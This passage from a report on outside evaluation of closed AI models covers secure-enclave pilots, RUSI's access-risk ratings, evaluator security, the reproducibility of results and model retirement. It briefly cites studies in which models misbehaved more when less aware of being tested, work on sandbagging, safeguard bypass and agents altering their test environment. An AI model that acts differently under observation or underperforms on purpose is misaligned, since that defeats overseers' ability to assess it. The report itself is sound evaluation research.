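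Homomorphic encryption would be an elegant solution because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models. They considered enclaves the most promising way to protect the inputs, although it was unknown in March 2025 whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights.

### An evaluation inside a secure enclave

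A secure enclave hides its contents even from the machine's operator, and it proves which software it is running through a process called attestation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how the non-profit OpenMined used one in a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. The evaluation went through these steps:

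1. Anthropic and AISI each set up a server running PySyft, OpenMined's software for working with data that its owner won't share. Each server held the owner's real asset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents.
2. The researcher studied the mock versions and used them to write her test in Python.
3. She submitted the code, along with rules on which inputs it could use, how it could run and who would get the output.
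4. Both organisations reviewed the code and rules, checked the enclave through attestation, and signed their approval.
5. The two servers sent the real model and the real test data to the enclave through encrypted channels.
6. The enclave ran the test and sent the results to the researcher. It then deleted what remained and shut down.

Attestation in step 4 relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash. The enclave's hardware records a hash for each layer of software, from the start-up code to the application, and signs the record with a key built into the chip. A verification service checks the signature, and the evaluator then compares the hashes with those of the software she approved. If someone has added a line that sends her questions to the developer, the hashes won't match.

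This identifies the software, but the evaluator also needs to know which model it loaded. The approved code can hash the weights file and include that hash in its signed results. Tlaie and Farrell recommend a check like this so that a developer can't substitute a cleaned-up model. A matching hash shows that the enclave ran the file the developer had registered, but not that customers get the same model. In principle, the evaluator could check this by looking for Finlayson and colleagues' signature in the logits from both the enclave and the public API, but only if the API still returns enough information.

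Attestation also requires the parties to trust whoever runs the verification services. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran them in the pilot, though Trask and colleagues say that anyone could run one. The parties have to trust the hardware too, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves.

The developer worries instead about leaks. Attestation proves that the enclave ran the approved code, but it doesn't stop that code from printing the model's weights. Protecting a closed model from a bad experiment therefore depends on the review in step 4, and the restrictions on probes and averages would have to be part of the code that the developer approves.

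### From GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and AISI used a public model and public data. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, replaced AISI's confidential tests. The enclave used an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues say GPU enclaves reduce performance by less than 5 per cent, but that figure comes from other work, and a test with five rows of data couldn't have measured it reliably. They expect larger models to bring new problems. A model that runs on many GPUs could leak information through the timing of messages between them.

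The remaining time, nearly 27 minutes, went mostly to agreeing on what to run. That is quick for a single test with a fixed design, but interpretability researchers often revise an experiment many times as they learn more. If each of 40 versions needed a similar call, the calls alone would take about 18 hours. The developer could avoid most of these calls by approving a general tool once, such as a program that trains a probe on any set of prompts and returns only the probe's accuracy. The researcher could then change her prompts freely, but she couldn't try a method the tool doesn't support.

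The pilot didn't hide GPT-2's architecture from the researcher. Trask and colleagues suggested that NNsight might help hide it in future, but NNsight would first have to stop giving users an outline of the model.

The first such test with a real closed model came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had let outsiders test a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave on Google's own cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

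| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) |
| Test data | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Work with activations | None reported | None reported |

The second pilot is good evidence that an enclave can protect both sides' real assets in a commercial setting. Google and OpenMined call the model "frontier class", but Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller, cheaper models, so the pilot doesn't show that the method works for the largest ones. The pilot was also a black-box evaluation, as far as the public accounts show. An enclave that sends prompts to a model could in principle record the model's activations too, but neither Isaac and colleagues nor OpenMined reports that anyone did so.

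The main benefit for evaluators is that they can keep their questions out of the developer's training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. Google previously relied on contracts and on promises not to log the prompts. But if Google can't see the prompts or responses, it can't notice if an evaluator is querying the model to copy it, so the approved code has to prevent that.

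NIST plans to use PySyft in its own collaboration with OpenMined on secure evaluation, which it expects to inform voluntary standards.

### RUSI's map of access and risk

In May 2026 RUSI published a framework to help developers and evaluators decide which protections each kind of access needs. It drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The framework covers closed models and private evaluators, but not regulators.

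It lists seven security risks. An adversary could:

- steal the model, or train a copy on its outputs;
- learn enough about how the developer built it to make something similar;
- tamper with the model;
- get round its safeguards;
- use stolen login details;
- keep using access that should have ended.

The seventh is accidental exposure, which needs no adversary. RUSI then rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

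| Type of access | Theft | Tampering | Safeguard bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, which RUSI calls indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Ordinary queries also carry risk, as both the ratings and the 2024 attacks show.

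RUSI's categories are too broad for deciding whether to allow a remote experiment. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and its high rating for theft assumes that someone can copy the weights directly. A researcher who receives only a probe's accuracy can't do that. "Changing internals" covers both retraining the model and steering it during a single run. Retraining can leave a backdoor that affects every later user, whereas a server like NDIF's removes a steering vector's effect when the request ends. A developer who applied the ratings without these distinctions could refuse a fairly safe experiment because it shares a category with a dangerous one.

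RUSI's list of protections is more useful for this purpose. To guard against theft, RUSI suggests enclaves, environments that block exports, logs of each session, security screening of staff, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. Developers would be responsible for the technical measures, while developers and evaluators would, in most cases, share responsibility for procedures and contracts. RUSI also wants both to pool information about security incidents, so that evidence can gradually replace the experts' estimates.

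### Security on the evaluator's side

A well-designed server can't protect data that an evaluator has already downloaded. RUSI gives the example of LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Meta couldn't take it back. If the researchers had worked on Meta's servers, they would have had no copy to leak.

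Other cases show how a smaller organisation can expose a larger one's information. Business Insider found that a contractor working for Anthropic had left a folder open to the public that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens from Salesloft, whose chatbot connects to Salesforce, and used them to download large amounts of data belonging to Salesloft's customers. An evaluator with remote access to a frontier model would hold similar credentials, though neither case involved a model evaluator.

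METR has described its precautions, as of February 2026, in unusual detail. It gives each unreleased model it receives from a developer an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or see its responses, and they work on a separate copy of METR's code. Staff must log in with a physical security key or a similar hardware-backed method, and most systems accept only devices that METR has approved in advance. Software flags suspicious logins and escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours.

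Many of the rules deal with conversation rather than hacking. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that a calendar entry can appear on a screen outside a meeting room, and that betting on a prediction market can reveal what they know. Even denying that METR has access to a model is risky, because people can then infer that it does have access when it declines to deny it.

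METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's security controls at one point in time. A Type II report would also test whether the controls worked over several months. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, but its description doesn't give their number or severity. A developer can see that METR has planned carefully, but would need the log or a Type II report to judge how well the plan works.

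Few university groups could afford all of this. Remote execution would leave them with less to protect. A group that received only accuracy figures from an enclave would have no weights, transcripts or activations that could leak, though it would have to guard its login details and unpublished prompts.

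## Whether anyone else can rerun the results

A university group that receives only accuracy figures from an enclave has little evidence to offer a sceptic, who would have to rerun the test. Whether she can do so depends on her access and on what counts as the same result.

### Three standards for a rerun

The strictest standard for a rerun is identical outputs, meaning the same text token for token, or the same activations to the last digit. A looser standard is the same measured rate, within sampling error. If a model broke a rule in 10 per cent of one evaluator's runs and 11 per cent of another's, the finding would still hold even if every transcript differed.

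The third standard is that someone reaches the same conclusion by another method. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning, while Anthropic steered the activations of Mythos Preview, and in both cases the model misbehaved more when it was less aware of being tested. A single flaw is unlikely to explain both results, so together they support the general claim better than two runs of the same experiment would. A token-for-token rerun repeats every mistake in the original test. But when two methods disagree, the result is hard to interpret. Anthropic's probe and its verbalizer agreed only weakly about Mythos Preview, and nobody could tell which was closer to the truth.

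The three standards require different things from the first team:

| What the second team needs | Identical outputs | Same rate | Same conclusion by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The same file | The same file | The same model, if the claim is about that model |
| System prompt and tools | Exact copies | Exact copies | A description |
| Sampling settings | The same, plus the random seed | The same | Its own choice |
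| Safeguards | The same filters on or off | The same filters on or off | Knowledge of which filters were on |
| Grader | Only for repeating the scores | The same grader and instructions | Preferably a different grader |
| Code | The test code, serving software, number format and hardware type | The test code | A clear statement of the claim |
| For white-box work | The layer, token position, and probe or steering vector | The same, with its threshold or strength | A probe or vector built from its own examples |

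### Why temperature zero doesn't fix the output

Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, which researchers call greedy decoding. In practice, the same prompt often still gives different text, even though it should always give the same text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that many evaluations still rely on greedy decoding to give the same text every time.

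The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 one at a time, 1,004 rounds to 1,000 at each step and the total is 1,000. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 1,000 and 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

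*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the order in which graphics processors add numbers can change with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a small batch, the software may split each sum between several cores to keep them busy, while with a large one it may give each core whole sums. Many people assume that the order depends on which core finishes first, but the post shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same answer every time. A customer's result therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, which she can neither see nor control.

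Horace He tested this on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by asking it 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It gave 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". Once one token differs, the model has a different text to continue from, so the answers diverge further. When he used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

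A bigger change in batch size doesn't necessarily change the output more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B. The answer from a batch of eight first differed from the reference at token 58, while the answers from batches of 32 and 128 matched it completely.

These differences can also affect scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The test has 30 questions, so 9 points is less than three questions. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all the variation, but API customers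 can't usually choose the number format.

Users of Anthropic's newest API version can't choose the temperature either. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, that version, dated 21 October 2026, rejects any request that sets a temperature, and earlier versions reject non-default values for Mythos Preview and for models from Claude 4.7 onwards.

Losing this setting matters less for measuring rates, because temperature zero can give a misleading rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 100 per cent across the questions. Its expected score is 67 per cent at the normal temperature but 75 per cent at zero, where the model always gives its more likely answer and so gets every question right on which its chance was above half. Miller advises against lowering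 the temperature just to reduce noise.

### What identical outputs cost

The fix that He built made the server slower. Answering 1,000 requests with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with his first version and 42 after one improvement. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that the slowdown also affects other users. A server handling 11 ordinary requests at once produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

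Newer designs reduce the slowdown. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens the fast way, then, only for requests that need repeatable answers, recomputes them in fixed-size groups and discards any that don't match. In *CoRun* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues instead pad every batch to the same size while the model generates text, which gave 15 to 324 per cent more output than the earlier kind of fix. A developer could therefore offer evaluators repeatable answers without slowing down the service for all its customers.

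The label "deterministic" still needs checking. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tested SGLang, a program for serving models. In 50 trials, it found up to 18 different outputs for one prompt in the ordinary mode and only one in the deterministic mode. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) used a harder test. They checked whether every logit matched to the last bit, and they varied other conditions besides the batch, for example by splitting a prompt into pieces or reusing saved computations. On the open model Gemma3-4B, the deterministic modes of SGLang and its rival vLLM produced mismatches in every kind of test. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons, though it was slower than the default modes.

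Even a successful fix applies to only one set-up. Zhao and colleagues don't promise the same output on different hardware, software versions or number formats, so a team that repeats an experiment three years later on new processors should expect different text.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Matching a rate doesn't require special software, but it takes a lot of runs. Suppose a model broke a rule in 10 per cent of the first team's runs, and a second team wants to be able to tell that rate from 15 per cent. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is:

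*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates. The first *z* is 1.96, which limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent. The second is 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, known as the test's power. So:

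*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The formula follows from the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two separate measurements as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 680 runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points. A measured difference must exceed 1.96 times that, or 3.5 points, to count as significant. If the true difference is 5 points, about 80 per cent of experiments will find a significant difference.

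If the true violation rates were 10 and 15 per cent, a comparison with 100 runs in each condition would find a significant difference only about 19 per cent of the time. A small rerun can therefore appear to confirm the first result even when the rates differ. If the first team counts 10 violations in 100 runs and the second counts 15, the difference isn't significant, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4 percentage points lower to 14 higher, so the second team hasn't ruled out a rate more than twice as high as the first.

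Rate limits and short access periods make it hard to complete 680 runs per condition. If each run is an agent task that takes two hours, and the developer allows ten at a time, two conditions of 680 runs would take more than 11 days of continuous work. In a week, which is the most that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team could finish 420 runs per condition, and its chance of detecting the difference would fall to about 59 per cent. At $40 a run, an illustrative price for a task that uses 2 million tokens, the full experiment would cost about $54,000. A slow test is also more likely to still be running when the developer changes its filters, so the team should alternate runs between the two conditions.

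The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the team writes 68 scenarios and runs each ten times, some scenarios will trigger the behavior more often than others, so runs of the same scenario will tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.3 between such runs, the 680 runs carry about as much information as 184 independent ones. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test in which many questions shared a passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to discarding almost nine in ten questions.

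Researchers can easily recover some precision by using the same scenarios in both conditions and comparing the scores on each one. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and similar standard errors, this halves the number of scenarios needed. A second team can do this only if the first publishes its results for each scenario.

### Codex and the retirement of models

Researchers cannot rerun results on a model that is no longer available. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained for programming. (OpenAI later reused the name for its programming tool.) The programmer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* (2023) that the model had been free to use in a test phase for more than a year. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science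 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts.

OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement for Codex. But if a researcher gets a different result from a newer model, she can't tell whether the change of model caused it or the original paper was wrong. After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex "for a limited period of time", without specifying how long or who would qualify.

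Notice periods are much longer now. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised versions, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown, though a preview model may get only two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Even so, the companies have withdrawn or are about to withdraw many of the models in recent safety research:

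| Model | Research on it or with it | Status on the developer's API in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apollo Research's edits to its reasoning | Shuts down on 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | AISI's attacks on its safeguards | Shuts down on 11 December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Retired in June and August 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outside tests lasting a week or less | Retired on 30 November 2026 |
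| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's search for unspoken test awareness | Deprecated, with no retirement date yet |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The AI investigator in AuditBench | Active, but guaranteed only until 15 October 2026 |

AuditBench, in the last row, studies open-weight models but uses a closed model, Haiku 4.5, as its investigator. If Anthropic retires Haiku 4.5, anyone will still be able to download the open-weight models, but nobody outside the company will be able to repeat the study with the same investigator.

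Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they manage, so a researcher who has lost access to a model on Anthropic's API may still find it there. OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

Companies also withdraw features. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for self-service fine-tuning in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new jobs. Fine-tuning was the most effective way to find hidden abilities in AISI's sandbagging game, and academics will soon need a special arrangement with OpenAI to try it on its closed models.

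### Preserved weights and research access

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of any model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that research on past models would otherwise be lost. Keeping the weights prevents an irreversible loss, but a researcher can't query a stored file until someone loads it onto servers, runs it with compatible software and gives her permission to use it.

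Anthropic hasn't promised to keep retired models available in general. It says the cost of doing so rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. The exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its chat product and, on request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intends to grant requests for API access liberally, but that it isn't committing to the same for other models. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users were fond of it, but users' fondness for a model is a poor predictor of whether researchers will need it.

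The commitment also doesn't mention much of what a rerun requires, including training checkpoints, helpful-only versions, safety classifiers and the software that served the model. AISI published results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview about a month apart, and a promise to preserve "Mythos Preview" wouldn't necessarily cover both. If Anthropic restored a model without its old filters, a second team could measure the model's behaviour but not the behaviour of the product people had used.

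### Which routes allow a rerun

API customers can usually check a reported rate while the model is still on sale. OpenAI sells dated versions, such as the GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025, so two teams can request the same one. They can't see whether the company changed a filter between their tests, and they can't count on identical outputs because they share servers with other customers. But any number of teams can try to repeat a result this way, which isn't true of deeper forms of access.

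Government tests are harder to repeat. Most researchers can run AISI's published tests only with the commercial filters on. The US institute, CAISI, is better placed because it has its own agreements with developers. But AISI reported ten attempts at a simulated attack for Mythos Preview, and repeating that number would be too few to confirm a success rate. No one can repeat AISI's July 2026 runs under the same conditions, because the agents changed the internet they were running on.

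An embedded evaluator's conclusions often come from documents and conversations rather than tests that another team could rerun. Another team can sometimes reach the same conclusion from different evidence, as METR did when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research partly because of its own tests. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is harder to repeat because OpenAI has deactivated the model behind most of the attack. A second team could still reanalyse the roughly 1,300 transcripts if OpenAI allowed it. That would check how the first team and its AI readers interpreted the evidence, but not whether the agents would behave the same way again.

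Enclaves come closest to allowing an exact rerun on a closed model. The signed results can identify the weights and the code, and if no other customer's requests share the machine, the batches can be the same each time. Findings by He suggest that the same batches on the same hardware and software should then give identical outputs. But the enclave deletes its contents afterwards, so even with the signed results, a second team would need fresh approval from the developer and from the owner of the test data.

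Work on NDIF meets all three standards most easily because the weights are public. A researcher can publish her code, layer and steering vector, and others can rerun the experiment on NDIF or their own machines. Their activations may differ in the last digits. This matters more for long answers, where a changed token is fed back into the model, than for an activation-patching experiment, which takes only one pass. A tiny rounding difference is therefore unlikely to turn a recovery of 0.75 into 0.5. NDIF's software has changed since the published design, so she should also record the version she used.

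### Partial remedies

Developers and evaluators could make results easier to check without publishing any weights. Each measure confirms something different:

| Remedy | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned checkpoint | That another team gets the same rate from the same version | That the test measures what its designers intended |
| Escrowed model | That an unaltered copy of the weights still exists | How the model behaves, until someone runs it |
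| Second evaluator with the same access | That the first team counted and reasoned correctly | Anything that depends on what the developer withheld from both |
| Signed run records | Which model, code and settings produced a result | That a new set of runs would agree |
| Repetition on an open model | That the method and code work | That the closed model behaves in the same way |

Pinning a checkpoint means keeping one version of a model available and unchanged for a stated period. For research, the developer would also have to keep the filters and system prompt fixed, or at least announce when they change. Anthropic's objection about cost applies mainly to models that run all the time. A developer could load a retired model for only a few booked weeks a year, much as NDIF loads models on request. Researchers would have to wait, but they rarely need a rerun urgently.

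With escrow, an independent body would hold an encrypted copy of the model and release it only under agreed conditions, such as a regulator's request or the developer's bankruptcy. This would cover a gap in Anthropic's commitment, which lasts only as long as the company does. The body would also need the serving software and classifiers. Keeping a second copy would increase the risk of theft, which the developer and the escrow body could reduce by each holding part of the decryption key.

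A second evaluator is the best check on judgement. Two teams that read the same interviews and internal reports may weigh them differently, and readers could see from their disagreement how much the conclusion depends on interpretation. The teams should work separately until both have written down their findings. If the developer chose the transcripts, both teams could still make the same mistake, so the second team should be able to draw its own sample of transcripts.

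Signed records are easy to produce, but their value depends on who or what signs them. A developer's signature shows only that the developer vouches for the record, whereas a signature from an enclave's hardware can provide evidence of which code ran. With either signature, an evaluator could still do 300 runs and publish only the 100 that suit her. Numbering every run in advance and accounting for the ones that failed would make such omissions much easier to spot.

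Open models let researchers test a method before anyone relies on it. A researcher can train one to behave differently during tests, as Hua and colleagues did, and see whether her probe or steering vector detects it. If it fails, she has good reason to doubt the method's results on a closed model. Even if it succeeds, the closed model may represent the idea differently, which she can check only with access to its activations.
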